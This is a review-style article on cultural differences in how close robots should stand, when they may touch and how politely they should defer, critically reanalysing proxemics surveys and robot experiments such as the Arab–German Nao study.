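# Cultural differences in how close robots should stand, when they may touch, and how far they should defer

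## Personal space, touch and politeness, and how studies measure culture

Cross-cultural human–robot interaction is the study of how people from different cultural groups respond to robots, and whether one way of behaving suits them all. Studies usually define a cultural group by nationality or first language. Experimenters vary how near a robot comes before it stops, whether it touches people, how it words a request or a refusal, and who gives way when a robot and a person reach a doorway together. Most of the ideas behind these experiments are older than the robots. Researchers took their distances from anthropology, their account of politeness from linguistics, and many of their cultural categories from surveys of values in different countries. The weaknesses of those sources carry over into the robot studies.

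### Hall's zones and contact cultures

The American anthropologist Edward Hall coined the word "proxemics" in the 1960s for the study of how people use distance and position when they interact. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Proxemics 101*, Hall interviewed many people from around the world to find out whether the distances they kept followed a pattern or were just personal quirks. Hall described four zones in *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), and *National Preferred Interpersonal Distance Curbs the Spread of COVID-19* (Gokmen, Turen and colleagues, 2020) gives them in feet and inches.

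| Zone | Distance | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | 0–46 cm (0–18 in) | Partners, family, very close friends |
| Personal | 46–122 cm (1.5–4 ft) | Conversation with friends |
| Social | 122–366 cm (4–12 ft) | Formal dealings, colleagues, strangers |
| Public | beyond 366 cm (12 ft) | Speeches and lectures |

Sources differ on where the social zone ends. *Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2017) ends it at 210 cm, probably because Hall split the zone at seven feet into a nearer and a farther half. A robot that stops 2.5 m away is therefore in the social zone by Hall's definition but in the public zone by the 2017 paper's. Hall also warned that his figures came mainly from middle-class adults in the north-eastern United States and did not represent Americans in general, let alone everyone. Later writers often quote the zones without this warning.

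Personal space is the area around a person in which the approach of another person or a robot causes discomfort. It is not the same as Hall's personal zone, despite the similar name. Experimenters usually locate its edge with a stop-distance test, in which someone or something approaches and the participant says when to stop. The edge can be at any distance, and it varies with who is approaching.

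Hall thought culture mattered more than anything else in setting these distances. He classed southern Europeans, Latin Americans and Arabs as contact cultures, in which people stand close and touch often, and North Americans, northern Europeans and Asians as non-contact cultures, in which people stand farther apart and touch less. Gokmen and colleagues cite two early studies that support this division: a 1968 comparison in which Greeks and Italians had smaller personal spaces than Swedes, Scots and Americans, and a study of foreign students in the United States. But many early researchers recruited their foreign participants on American campuses, as Sorokowska and colleagues point out. Some other comparisons did not produce the expected order, results for Asian groups were mixed, and nobody had studied spacing preferences in Africa.

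Authors also disagree about which places have contact cultures. *The Effect of Gender, Age, and Nationality on the Personal Space Preferences*, a study of Iranian and German children in hospitals, classes France and Eastern Europe as contact cultures but not Russia. Because the classifications vary so much, a researcher can usually find one that fits the result.

### What 8,943 people in 42 countries preferred

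Sorokowska and colleagues ran the broadest test of the idea in 2013. They recruited 8,943 people at 53 sites in 42 countries through advertisements, personal contacts and shopping malls, because they wanted ordinary residents rather than students. Each person filled in a paper form that showed two human figures, A and B, joined by a scale from 0 to 220 cm. Participants imagined they were A and marked where B should stop for a comfortable conversation, once each for a stranger, an acquaintance and a close person. The method's main advantage is that a picture needs little translation.

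Average distances from strangers differed a good deal between countries. Newstalk, an Irish radio station, gives 80 cm in Argentina and Peru and 81 cm in Bulgaria at the near end, and 127 cm in Saudi Arabia, 130 cm in Hungary and 140 cm in Romania at the far end. The distance in England was about a metre (Jarrett, 2017, *You're in my space! How preferred interpersonal distance varies across the world*). These numbers are approximate. The original article shows the country averages in a chart, which Gokmen and colleagues had to measure with image software to reuse the figures.

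People accepted smaller distances from acquaintances than from strangers, and the countries kept roughly the same order (the correlation between stranger and acquaintance distances was 0.69). Creighton, Capistrano and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the European data in *Physical Spacing and Social Interaction Before the Global Pandemic* and found that the average distance for acquaintances reached a metre only in Hungary and Estonia.

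The order of countries changed much more for close people, and the correlation with stranger distance fell to 0.38. Romanians, who kept strangers farthest away, let close people come to about 50 cm. Norwegians, who ranked in the middle for strangers, let close people come to about 40 cm, the shortest distance of any country. Saudis stood farther from people close to them than Argentinians did from strangers, according to Quartz's *Researchers quantified how close is too close to get to another person*. So no single distance describes a country's preferences. This matters for robots because nobody has settled whether a household robot after six months is more like a stranger, an acquaintance or something else.

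Sorokowska and colleagues did not include Hall's division in their statistical models, so readers can only compare the ranking with his list by eye. *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (MinnPost, 2017) lists Argentina, Peru, Bulgaria, Ukraine and Austria as the closest with strangers, and Romania, Hungary, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Uganda as the farthest. Argentina and Peru fit Hall's division, but Saudi Arabia does not, and Austria's place near Peru is unexpected. The United States came 13th closest, at about 90 cm, and Germany 14th, so people in these two supposedly non-contact countries let strangers nearer than people in about two thirds of the others. In the analysis by Creighton and colleagues, Portugal, in southern Europe, has a distance similar to those of Norway and Switzerland, at around a metre or more. The MIT Press Reader still repeats the popular version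 of Hall's division in advice to travellers, saying that people in the Middle East converse at closer range than Americans.

The countries that don't fit Hall's map also call for caution. Romania's place at the top rests on 56 people, the smallest sample in the survey, and 48 of them were women. The form didn't specify the sex of person B, and a Saudi woman who pictures a strange man may well mark a different point from one who pictures a strange woman. Saudi Arabia was one of the countries where men's and women's answers for strangers differed most. The 42 country averages span 60 cm, so the average gap between neighbouring ranks is only about 1.5 cm, and a country's exact rank means very little. The survey does show that the two ends differ, and that Hall's map is a poor guide to which country belongs at which end.

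Sorokowska and colleagues also looked for what might explain the differences. Women wanted 3.7 cm more distance than men from a stranger and 2.7 cm more from an acquaintance, with no difference for close people. Each extra year of age added 0.08 cm for acquaintances and close people, or about 4 cm over fifty years, but made no detectable difference for strangers. Temperature was linked to larger differences. For each additional degree in a site's yearly average, people let strangers 0.82 cm nearer but kept close people 1.27 cm farther away. A twenty-degree gap therefore corresponds to roughly 16 cm less for strangers and 25 cm more for close people. Disease burden, population growth, national development and a measure of collectivism had no significant effect. The temperature result is only a correlation across 42 countries, and warm countries differ from cold ones in many other ways.

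The article reports overall averages of 135.1 cm for strangers, 91.7 cm for acquaintances and 31.9 cm for close people, but these cannot be averages of participants' answers. No country's average for close people was below Norway's, at about 40 cm, and only Romania's average for strangers exceeded 135 cm. The reported figures match the intercepts of the statistical models, which are the values the models predict when temperature, age and every other predictor are zero.

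Sorokowska and colleagues acknowledge a deeper limit of the survey, which is that participants marked their preferred distance on paper and may stand at a different distance from a real person. The survey's 2013 figures are also dated. *COVID-19 and social distancing* (Croy, Avsec and colleagues, 2024) compared two cross-cultural surveys with nearly 14,000 cases in total, one from two years before the pandemic and one from May and June 2021. Preferred distances had grown by 54% overall, and they had grown in every country. They may have shrunk since, but the increase shows that a country's preferred distance in 2013 is not a fixed national trait.

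The method of measurement can reverse the order of countries. In *Cultural and relational factors in interpersonal distance regulation*, Iandolo, López de la Nieta and colleagues (2026) tested 305 university students in Madrid, Trento and Nagasaki. Six figures (a robot, a boy, a girl, a man, a woman and an elderly woman) walked towards the participant on a laptop screen, and the participant pressed a key when a figure was too close. The path was 10.36 screen units long, and on average Spaniards stopped the figures with 8.42 units left, Italians with 7.72 and Japanese with 7.34. Hall's scheme implies the opposite order. Earlier research, cited in *Childhood maltreatment is linked to larger preferred interpersonal distances* (Haim-Nachum, Sopp and colleagues, 2024), also used a virtual task but found that East Asians kept larger distances than Europeans. Iandolo and colleagues suggest that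 norms from face-to-face life may not carry over to a flat screen. The averages also combine the robot with five human figures, so they don't show how far each nationality prefers to stay from robots.

### Touch

Hall's label covers both closeness and touch, but the two don't always go together. In the surveys that Croy and colleagues compared, people preferred larger distances during the pandemic than before it, yet reported touching others more. So a person who lets a robot stand close has not, by doing so, agreed to let it put a hand on their shoulder.

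Affective touch is meant to express feeling, such as a comforting pat, while instrumental touch is needed to do a job, such as lifting a patient or guiding an arm into a sleeve. The person being touched has to infer the purpose. A robot that lays its hand on a patient's forearm may be steadying the arm for a blood-pressure cuff or offering sympathy, and the pressure on the skin could be the same. An experimenter who wants to compare cultures therefore has to control what participants believe the touch is for, as well as where and how hard the robot touches them.

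Who touches whom matters as much. People keep control over their own bodies when they stroke a robot's head or push it out of the way, but when a robot touches them, they give up some of that control to a machine that may be strong and hard to read. Someone might happily touch a robot but refuse to let it touch them. A hospital therefore cannot use a study in which people stroke a robot seal to determine whether its patients will accept a robot that strokes them. Watching a video of a robot touching somebody else is even further from the experience of being touched.

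### Politeness and what it leaves out

Most work on robot politeness goes back to Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory, best known in its 1987 version. Its central idea, taken from the sociologist Erving Goffman, is face, the public self-image that a person wants to keep up when dealing with others. Brown and Levinson divided face into positive face, the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face, the wish to be left free to act. They used the term "face-threatening acts" for things people say that threaten either kind. For example, criticism threatens positive face, and a request threatens negative face because it presses the hearer to do something.

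How serious the threat is depends, in their account, on a sum:

W = D + P + R

W is the weight of the threat. D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, meaning how well they know each other, not the physical distance that Hall's zone of the same name describes. P is the power the hearer has over the speaker. R is the size of the imposition, as people in that culture rank it. The larger W is, the more a speaker should soften the words.

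Take a delivery robot in a hospital that needs somebody to step away from the lift, and score each term from 1 to 5. (The scores are made up; the theory supplies no units.) If the person is Sam, a porter who works beside the robot every day, D, P and R might all be 1 and W is 3. If it is a senior surgeon whom the robot has never met and who is in the middle of a conversation, D and P might be 4 and R might be 2, which makes 10. Brown and Levinson listed five courses open to a speaker, in rising order of caution:

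- Say it outright: "Move away from the lift."
- Appeal to positive face with friendliness and common ground: "Morning, Sam! Shall we squeeze in together?"
- Respect negative face with apology and indirectness: "I'm sorry to interrupt. Could you possibly let me reach the lift?"
- Drop a hint that the hearer can ignore: "These doors close quickly."
- Say nothing and wait.

Either of the first two would do for Sam. For the surgeon, the theory points to the apology or something more cautious. If the robot instead asks Sam to stay after the shift and unload it, D and P stay the same, but R might be 5, which would raise W to 7, and the cheerful version would start to sound presumptuous.

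Culture affects the sum through the values people give each term. Asking a stranger to move may seem trivial in one group and intrusive in another, and a surgeon's rank may matter more in one hospital than in the next. Brown and Levinson meant the structure to hold everywhere, but the linguist Sachiko Ide objected in 1989 that a speaker of Japanese often has no strategy to choose, because the grammar requires a level of formality and the relationship determines which one. The terms also don't simply add up. *Should robots be polite?* (2023), an interview study from Bielefeld University, cites experiments in which power and distance affected politeness in different ways and interacted with mood and gender. It also describes a rival account by Helen Spencer-Oatey, in which behaviour can offend against a person's rights or goals as well as their face. On this account, a robot that cuts into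 a queue infringes the rights of the people waiting, whether or not it affects their self-image.

It is also unclear what D and P mean when the speaker is a machine. The Bielefeld researchers interviewed 17 native German speakers, most of them students, and showed them a talking robot head called Furhat halfway through. The participants mostly expected a robot to use polite language by rule and for a practical purpose, without the social motives they expect from people. The sample was small and limited to one language, and the interviewers asked about expectations before anyone had spoken with the robot. In other experiments, people liked polite robots better once they met them.

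Politeness concerns how something is worded, while deference means giving priority to another person's wishes, status or right of way. Assertiveness means pressing a request or holding a course when a person has not agreed to it. Suppose a care home resident who has not yet taken the evening tablets tells a robot to leave the room. "I'm so sorry, I know you'd like some peace, but I have to stay until you've taken these" is polite and assertive. "Fine. Going." is rude and deferential. In a corridor, a robot can defer by stopping or be assertive by rolling on, without speaking. The terms overlap slightly in Brown and Levinson's work, where one politeness strategy is called "give deference" and consists of honorifics and humble phrasing, but a robot can use Japanese honorifics and still not let anyone past.

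An experiment that changes a robot's wording and its deference together can't separate their effects. For example, if researchers compare a courteous robot that waits with a blunt robot that insists, and participants in one country dislike the blunt one more, the researchers can't tell whether the participants objected to its wording or its insistence.

### Sorting people into cultures

Most studies sort participants by nationality or country of residence, which is easy to collect and check. Iandolo and colleagues acknowledge using country as a "pragmatic proxy" for cultural norms. Other researchers, such as those in Bielefeld, sort by native language, which makes sense when they are studying wording. But grouping people by language doesn't always give the same groups as sorting them by country. Haim-Nachum and colleagues, for example, offered their test in several languages, including Afrikaans,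 English and Xhosa, and then analysed the answers by country.

A more ambitious method uses scores from the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who analysed questionnaires that IBM gave its employees around the world between 1967 and 1973. Later papers such as *Cultural Perspectives, Feelings and Coping Behaviors during the COVID-19 Pandemic* still quote his definition of culture as "the collective programming of the mind". Hofstede derived four dimensions on which countries differ. Power distance is how far less powerful people accept that power is unequal. Individualism, the opposite of collectivism, is how far people look after themselves and their immediate family instead of relying on a wider group. Uncertainty avoidance is how uneasy people are with ambiguous situations, and masculinity is how much they value competition and achievement over care and quality of life. Hofstede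 later added long-term orientation and indulgence. Each country has a score on each dimension, roughly from 0 to 100. In the original list, the United States scores 91 on individualism and Japan scores 46.

A robot researcher who uses these scores assigns each participant their country's score and uses it to explain the results. Perhaps the Japanese participants preferred the indirect robot because Japan is more collectivist. With only two countries, though, the scores add nothing to nationality. Everyone from Japan has the same score, so any difference between the two samples will line up equally well with every dimension on which Japan and the United States differ, and with unrelated differences such as food prices. Even with 42 countries, collectivism may not explain the results. Sorokowska and colleagues tested it against their distance data, using another author's index that covered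 more countries than Hofstede's. A one-point change in the index was associated with a difference of a quarter of a centimetre in distance from strangers, far inside the margin of error.

The alternative is to give participants a self-report scale, on which they rate statements about, for example, how much they defer to their family's wishes or how far they think a junior should contradict a senior. Two people from one country can then get different scores, so a researcher can check whether a value correlates with the preference being studied. One weakness is that people tend to judge themselves against those around them, so a fairly independent person in a very independent town may rate their own independence as only moderate.

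Differences among people within each country limit every method that works by country. The size of these differences can be estimated from an online test by Haim-Nachum and colleagues, in which 2,986 adults in 43 countries watched a line figure approach and pressed a key when they began to feel uncomfortable. The researchers used the time before the key press as their measure of distance. The variance between countries was 0.34 and the remaining variance within countries was 0.98, so country accounted for about 26% of the total. This figure is rough because 26 of the countries contributed four people or fewer, and some of the variation within countries must come from slow internet connections and from people who found the scene hard to imagine.

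This estimate is rough, but it shows how far a national average can mislead about one person. A gap of one standard deviation of the country averages is fairly ordinary between two countries. If preferences follow a bell curve, a random person from the country that prefers more space will want less space than a random person from the other country about one time in three.

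## Arab and German participants standing with two small robots

*Investigating the Influence of Culture on Proxemic Behaviors for Humanoid Robots* (Eresha, Häring and colleagues, 2013) reports an early test of whether cultural differences in distance carry over to robots. Twelve Arabs and twelve Germans took part, six men and six women in each group. The researchers used Hall's contact cultures and Hofstede's individualism scores to predict that the Germans would keep more distance. Both groups averaged about 170 cm tall, so height can't explain a difference in where they stood. The robots were two Naos, humanoids 56 cm tall with arms, legs and a head but no facial expressions. Lights showed that they were on, but in this first study they didn't move or speak.

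### Placing the robots

Each participant did two tasks, in random order, in a session of about ten minutes. In one, a Nao already stood in the room, and the participant imagined it in a friendly conversation with a second Nao and placed the second one at a comfortable distance. In the other, the participant was part of the conversation, and placed the second robot before choosing their own spot. The averages follow, with the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individuals differed, in brackets.

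| Distance | Arabs | Germans | Germans minus Arabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot to robot, no person in the group | 39.8 cm (8.3) | 42.3 cm (8.2) | 2.6 cm |
| Robot to robot, person in the group | 60.2 cm (18.6) | 59.1 cm (17.7) | −1.1 cm |
| Person to robots | 65.8 cm (19.7) | 85.6 cm (26.3) | 19.8 cm |

Germans stood about 20 cm farther from the robots than Arabs did, as predicted. But Eresha and colleagues had also predicted that Germans would put the two robots farther apart, and they didn't.

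This counts against the idea that people project their own norms onto robots. Suppose people have a rule for how far apart two friendly speakers should stand, and apply it to anything roughly human in shape. A German used to larger distances would then leave more space between the robots than an Arab used to smaller ones. Germans kept 30% more distance from the robots than Arabs did, and 30% more between the robots would have been about 12 cm. When the robots talked alone, the 95% confidence interval for the difference (the range of true values that fits the data reasonably well) runs from about −4 to 10 cm. Although the study was small, it could probably have detected projection of that size.

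Eresha and colleagues suggest that neither group saw the robots as members of its own culture. A simpler explanation is that personal space concerns one's own discomfort. Two Naos standing 40 cm apart don't intrude on anybody, so participants had no discomfort to guide them and may have relied on what looked right.

Both groups widened the gap between the robots from about 40 cm to 60 cm when they joined the conversation. The Arab participants formed a nearly equilateral triangle with the robots, while the German participants stood farther from the robots than the robots were from each other.

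### How much the groups overlap

Whether 20 cm is a big gap depends on how much people within each group differ. The two standard deviations for the distance between person and robots combine to about 23.2 cm (the square root of the average of their squares). Dividing the gap by this figure gives the standardised difference:

19.8 / 23.2 ≈ 0.85

Psychologists conventionally call an effect size above 0.8 large, but the groups still overlap a lot. The average Arab participant stood 65.8 cm from the robots, which is 19.8 cm closer than the German average, or 0.75 of a German standard deviation. If distances roughly follow a bell curve, about 23% of Germans stand closer than the average Arab, and about 16% of Arabs stand farther away than the average German. If one Arab and one German were chosen at random, the Arab would be the one farther from the robots about 27% of the time.

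A robot that stops at the German participants' average distance will be closer than about half of them would have stood.

These percentages treat the averages as exact, but averages from twelve people per group are imprecise. The standard error of the gap is 23.2 × √(1/12 + 1/12), or about 9.5 cm, so the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to nearly 40 cm. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives t ≈ 2.1 and p ≈ .05. If Arabs and Germans didn't differ at all, samples of this size would show a gap at least this large about one time in twenty.

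Eresha and colleagues report stronger evidence, with p below .01, but it isn't possible to tell how they got this figure. They describe a "mixed factorial ANOVA and planned contrasts". An ANOVA, or analysis of variance, tests several averages together, and a contrast then compares particular ones. They don't specify which contrast they used. The ANOVA's degrees of freedom (2 and 44) fit one value per participant for each of the three distances, so they probably didn't count each person's distances to the two robots as separate observations.

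The contrast may have pooled the spread of all three distances, which would give t ≈ 2.75 and p just under .01. That would overstate the evidence, because people varied much less in how they spaced the robots than in where they stood themselves. The ANOVA also showed that the difference between the groups depended on the distance measured (p < .05), as in the table. The evidence for a cultural gap is suggestive but weaker than the reported p-value implies. If the true gap were 20 cm, a repeat of the study with the same number of participants would have only about an even chance of reaching p < .05.

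It's also unclear which people the result describes, because Eresha and colleagues call one group "Arab" without naming any countries. The countries matter because Saudis in Sorokowska and colleagues' survey kept strangers farther away than Germans did, the opposite of this result. For *Understanding Cultural Preferences for Social Robots*, Korn, Akalin and Gouveia (2021) surveyed 794 people in Germany, Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia about the roles, abilities and appearance they wanted in a robot. Preferences differed even among countries with similar cultural backgrounds. Their survey wasn't about distance, but it gives a reason not to expect twelve people to represent the Arab world.

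### When the robots walked up

People chose where to stand in the first study, but a working robot has to set its own distance, so Eresha and colleagues ran a second study in which the Naos approached the participants. These were again twelve Arabs and twelve Germans, mostly the same people as before. The robots began 1.5 m from the participant and 40 cm apart, talking to each other. After a fixed time they looked at the participant, walked over while spreading out to 60 cm, and stopped at either 65 cm (the "Arab setting") or 85 cm (the "German setting"). The researchers had them say hello and then speak gibberish, so that nobody would react to the content.

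Before meeting the robots, participants filled in the Negative Attitude toward Robots Scale, a standard questionnaire. Everyone then experienced both settings, and the researchers balanced the order. After each setting, participants rated on five-point scales how friendly, cold, pushy, and interested in them the robots seemed, how much the robots seemed to like them, and how much they liked the robots. At the end, they described how they thought the settings had differed and said which they preferred.

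Half of each group preferred the Arab distance and half the German one. The ratings showed no significant differences either. This is disappointing for cultural matching, especially since the two distances were averages from largely the same people.

Eresha and colleagues call the data inconclusive, mainly because so many other things could have affected participants' reactions. Half the participants noticed no difference in distance. The face detection sometimes picked up something in the background, which made a robot look away from the person it was talking to, and some participants found this rude. Others thought the robots' movements were too synchronized. The gibberish unsettled several people, and two Germans said they thought the robots were planning to attack them.

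The researchers then looked only at participants who had noticed the distance and weren't distracted by other things. Five of the six Arabs preferred the Arab setting. Of the seven Germans, four preferred the German setting, two the Arab setting, and one neither. Eresha and colleagues see a tendency in the predicted direction, but they picked out this subgroup after the full comparison had failed. The Arabs as a whole split evenly, so the six left out must have preferred the German setting five to one. Even if the researchers had chosen the subgroup in advance, a split at least this favourable to the prediction would occur by chance about one time in eight if culture made no difference.

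People's choices were more closely related to their attitudes to robots than to their culture. Participants who preferred the nearer setting averaged 2.75 on the questionnaire, against 3.68 for those who preferred the farther one, where a higher score means a more negative attitude. This difference was significant, while Arabs and Germans had almost identical scores (3.19 and 3.25). The researchers also ran this analysis only after the main comparison had shown no clear difference, and many of the people in it hadn't noticed the distances they were choosing between. Still, the result suggests that it may be more useful to ask people how they feel about robots than where they are from.

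The gaze errors may have mattered more than the 20 cm. In a pilot at the same laboratory (*Cultural Behaviors of Virtual Agents in an Augmented Reality Environment*), Obaid, Damian and colleagues had ten Egyptians and ten Germans walk up to a pair of virtual characters seen through a headset. The characters could combine the distance the researchers expected of one culture with the eye contact they expected of the other. Participants' average heart rate rose slightly above its level for the whole session when only the eye contact was foreign, but stayed below that level when only the distance was. The researchers drew no firm conclusion from 20 people, but if gaze does affect people more than distance, a robot with faulty gaze is poorly suited to testing the effect of distance.

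### From a knee-high robot to an adult-sized one

A standing adult looks down at a Nao, so stepping back increases the distance between their faces by less than the distance stepped. If the person's eyes are 160 cm from the floor and the robot's are 50 cm, moving from 66 to 86 cm away along the floor puts their faces only about 11 cm further apart. People may also step back from a very short robot to see it without craning their necks. Neither point applies to a robot of the participant's own height, so there's no reason to assume that the distances carry over.

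In *Factors Influencing The Human Preferred Interaction Distance*, Rajamohan, Scully-Allison and colleagues asked 40 American students to mark the edges of Hall's four zones around a 58 cm Nao and around a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, set to a height of 133 or 164.5 cm. The edge of the personal zone was 41–52 cm from the Nao and 60–75 cm from the PR2 at its higher setting. This difference was about as large as the one between Arabs and Germans in the 2013 study. The robots differ in more than height, but just raising the PR2 from its lower setting to its higher one added 8–14 cm.

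The American data suggest that a bigger robot may not add the same distance for everybody. Women kept more distance than men on average, and the difference was statistically clear only with the tall PR2. The Arab–German gap could likewise grow with a bigger robot, or shrink if a large machine makes everyone cautious.

How close people let a larger robot come can also depend on how it holds its arms. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) had a 118 cm humanoid walk towards 41 seated people. The participants stopped it at about 62–66 cm when its arms hung down and at about 98 cm when it held them straight out. Part of that increase is the length of the arms, since the researchers measured from the robot's centre.

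Talking with a robot may make people more comfortable having it close. In *SensHRPS* (Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025), 19 people in Germany chatted with Ameca, a 187 cm robot with a silicone face. Their average comfort fell only from 8.3 out of 10 at 2 m to 7.6 at half a metre, though individual ratings at half a metre ranged from 2.8 to 9.8. The robot stayed in one place, and the experimenters always started participants far away and moved them closer, so people had already talked with it for nine minutes before they sat half a metre from it. The study doesn't isolate the effect of speech, but it shows that many people will tolerate a tall robot at close range under some conditions.

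Eresha and colleagues planned to follow up with a stop-distance test that compared cultures. Mohammad Obaid, one of the 2013 team, later used this method with other colleagues, again with a silent Nao. But all 22 participants in Obaid, Sandoval and colleagues' 2016 study, *Stop! That is Close Enough. How Body Postures Influence Human-Robot Proximity*, were born in New Zealand. When participants approached the robot, they stopped on average 50 cm away if it was standing and 35 cm away if it was sitting. This 15 cm difference is three quarters of the gap between Arabs and Germans. The researchers deliberately kept nationality constant and left the comparison between cultures to later work.

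## Online studies of robot distance in China, the United States, Argentina and India

Few teams have been able to test one robot on enough people in each of several countries. Online studies avoid this problem by replacing the physical robot with an on-screen version. All participants judge the same robot in the same place, and researchers can recruit hundreds of people instead of two dozen. However, participants don't experience a physical robot standing beside them.

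In the first of two online studies, people judged how near a robot should come to a group. In the second, participants controlled the robot themselves.

### A robot joins a family of three

Joosse, Poppe and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural Differences in how an Engagement-Seeking Robot should Approach a Group*, surveyed people in the United States, Argentina and China. An engagement-seeking robot tries to start an interaction, for example to offer directions. Participants looked at overhead pictures of a robot that had come up to a family of three, and rated how appropriate its approach was. The robot stood in one of three positions at one of six distances between 20 and 120 cm, for a total of 18 arrangements.

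People who stop to talk in a group usually form a rough circle. Adam Kendon, who studied how people arrange themselves in conversation, called this an F-formation and divided it into three areas. The o-space is the empty middle, which everyone faces and can reach. The p-space is the ring where people stand, and the r-space is the area behind them. A newcomer normally waits in the r-space until somebody notices, and then the others make room. A robot joining a group has to do the same without cutting through the o-space or coming up behind someone.

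The direction of a robot's approach matters as well as its distance. *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation*, a review of how robots navigate among people, describes a study in which a robot approached seated pairs from eight directions. The pairs were more comfortable when it came from in front of both people than from behind both. Direction made no significant difference when the seats were arranged so that no direction was in front of both people or behind both. In another study in the review, people liked a robot to approach from the front left or front right and disliked an approach from behind.

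The review summarises the best distance in Joosse and colleagues' survey as about 0.8–1.0 m from the centre of the group, but Hall's zones are measured from a person. To convert between the two, suppose three people stand evenly spaced around a circle with a radius of 60 cm (a made-up but reasonable size). A robot 80 cm from the centre is 72 cm from its two nearest neighbours if it stands in the gap between them. If it stands directly behind one person, it is 20 cm from that person's back. Even at 1 m from the centre, it would be only 40 cm behind them, inside the intimate zone.

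A navigation program needs a rule for the space a group shares as well as one for each person's intimate zone. If the robot drove through a gap in the same circle and stopped in the exact centre, it would be 60 cm from everyone and outside their intimate zones, but in the middle of their conversation.

### What the three countries preferred

Joosse and colleagues expected people to hold a robot to the same standard as a human stranger and to want it outside the intimate zone, and the ratings matched this. This is probably the most useful result for a designer, because it gives a minimum distance. The farthest picture was at 120 cm, so the survey couldn't measure how people would feel about a robot that stopped 2 m away, but the review's range of 0.8–1.0 m suggests that approval peaked before 120 cm.

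People don't always keep to that minimum when they approach a robot themselves. In *Come Closer* (2023), researchers watched visitors walk up to a stationary robot receptionist in a public place. Those who talked to it stood between 0.41 and 1.47 m away, and those who didn't talk stood between 0.23 and 2.08 m away. The paper presents this as evidence against Hall's zones and against media equation theory, which holds that people treat machines by the social rules they use for other people. That conclusion is too strong, because one unusually bold visitor and one unusually shy one can set the ends of a range. The visitors could also stop or leave whenever they liked, whereas the family in the pictures had a robot come to them, so someone happy to lean in to inspect a robot might still not want it to roll up to within 23 cm.

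The predictions about culture were less accurate. Joosse and colleagues treated both China and Argentina as contact cultures and expected people there to accept closer approaches than Americans would.

| | China | Argentina | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall's list | Non-contact | Contact | Non-contact |
| Joosse and colleagues' prediction | Contact | Contact | Non-contact |
| Ratings in the survey | Accepted closer approaches than Americans | Similar to Americans | Less accepting of close approaches than Chinese |

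The prediction was right for China and wrong for Argentina, and Hall's list is wrong for both. Tossing a coin for each country would also get one of the two comparisons right on average, so the survey gives no reason to trust the labels. Joosse and colleagues describe the Chinese answers as "high-contact responses", but this only renames the result. The term "contact culture" can't predict anything if it means whichever country turns out to accept closer approaches.

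The Argentine result is less surprising given Sorokowska and colleagues' survey, in which Argentinians let human strangers come only about 10 cm closer than Americans did. If the six pictured distances were evenly spaced, neighbouring pictures differed by 20 cm, twice the gap the researchers would have been trying to detect.

### How much weight the survey can bear

Of the 244 people who took part, the researchers excluded 63, about a quarter. This left 181: 86 Americans, 66 Argentinians and 29 Chinese. Exclusions on this scale are common in online surveys, where some people click through without reading. They can bias a comparison between countries if one country loses many more people than another, because those who remain may be more careful or more highly educated than its population as a whole.

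The group sizes make some comparisons less precise than others. With 29 Chinese and 86 Americans, the standard error of the difference between their averages is √(1/29 + 1/86), or about 0.21 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 0.42 standard deviations either side of the difference the survey found. A true difference of half a standard deviation could appear in the survey as almost no difference or as a very large one. For Argentinians and Americans, the interval extends about 0.32 standard deviations either side.

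This is still much more precise than the experiment with Arabs and Germans, where the interval extended about 0.8 either side. If Argentinians and Americans had differed as much in their ratings as Arabs and Germans did in where they stood, the survey would almost certainly have detected it. The similar ratings therefore rule out a large difference in what people in these samples thought of the pictures, but not a small one.

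The three samples also differed in age and in the ratio of men to women. Sex alone probably can't explain much, since women and men in Sorokowska and colleagues' survey differed by less than 4 cm in the distance they wanted from strangers. Age made no detectable difference to the distance people wanted from human strangers, but it could still matter with robots, because younger people may have had more experience with them or been quicker to treat the pictures as a game. Adjusting for age and sex statistically wouldn't help much with so few Chinese participants, since dividing them by sex and into three age bands would leave about five people in each of the six groups.

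Another problem is that people in different countries may use rating scales differently. In an invented example, Americans give a robot at 40 cm an average of 3 out of 7 and a robot at 100 cm an average of 5. If Chinese participants give 4 and 6, they rate both robots one point higher than Americans do, so they may just be more generous with their marks. If they give 4.5 and 5, they mind closeness less. A higher Chinese rating for the near pictures is therefore not enough to show a difference in how people feel about closeness, unless the gap between countries shrinks as the robot moves away.

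The review's range of 0.8–1.0 m also needs care when applied to a single country. It is one range for the whole sample, 84% of which was American or Argentine. The Chinese participants accepted closer approaches, so a robot using this range in Beijing would keep a distance based mostly on the preferences of people elsewhere.

### When the person is driving the robot

A telepresence robot is a screen and camera on wheels that someone drives remotely to talk to people in another place. This changes the problem of distance because the operator chooses how close the robot comes to a bystander, but sees the approach as a face getting larger on a screen.

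*My Telepresence, My Culture?* (2018) reports an online study in which 774 people in the United States and India took the role of a telepresence robot's operator in a simulation. Operators in the two countries kept different distances from other people, and the difference was consistent with earlier research on distances between humans. People therefore seem to keep some of their habits of personal distance when they operate a robot.

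The 2013 experiment with Arabs and Germans suggested that cultural differences in distance appear mainly when a person's own body is involved. An operator's body isn't involved, so perhaps the operators treated the robot as their own body, or perhaps they considerately kept the distance they thought the bystander would want. Operators who treat the robot as their own body should keep the same distance wherever the robot is, while considerate ones should change it when they learn that the bystander is from another country.

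The sample is large enough to make it fairly certain that a difference exists, but not that the difference is large enough to matter. If the 774 people were divided equally between the two countries, a gap of only 0.14 standard deviations would be enough for p < .05. With a gap that small, a random person from the country that keeps more distance would choose a smaller distance than a random person from the other country about 46% of the time, compared with 50% if the countries did not differ. A designer needs to know the gap in centimetres before deciding whether to program separate behaviour for each country.

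Being "in line with" earlier research is also a weak standard when the earlier findings conflict. *My Telepresence, My Culture?* starts from the idea that people tend to have the same cultural preferences for an approaching robot as for an approaching human. It cites both the Arab–German experiment and Joosse and colleagues' survey. The idea may be right, but those two studies don't establish it, because Arabs and Germans didn't differ overall in the distance they preferred from approaching robots, and Joosse and colleagues' prediction failed for Argentina.

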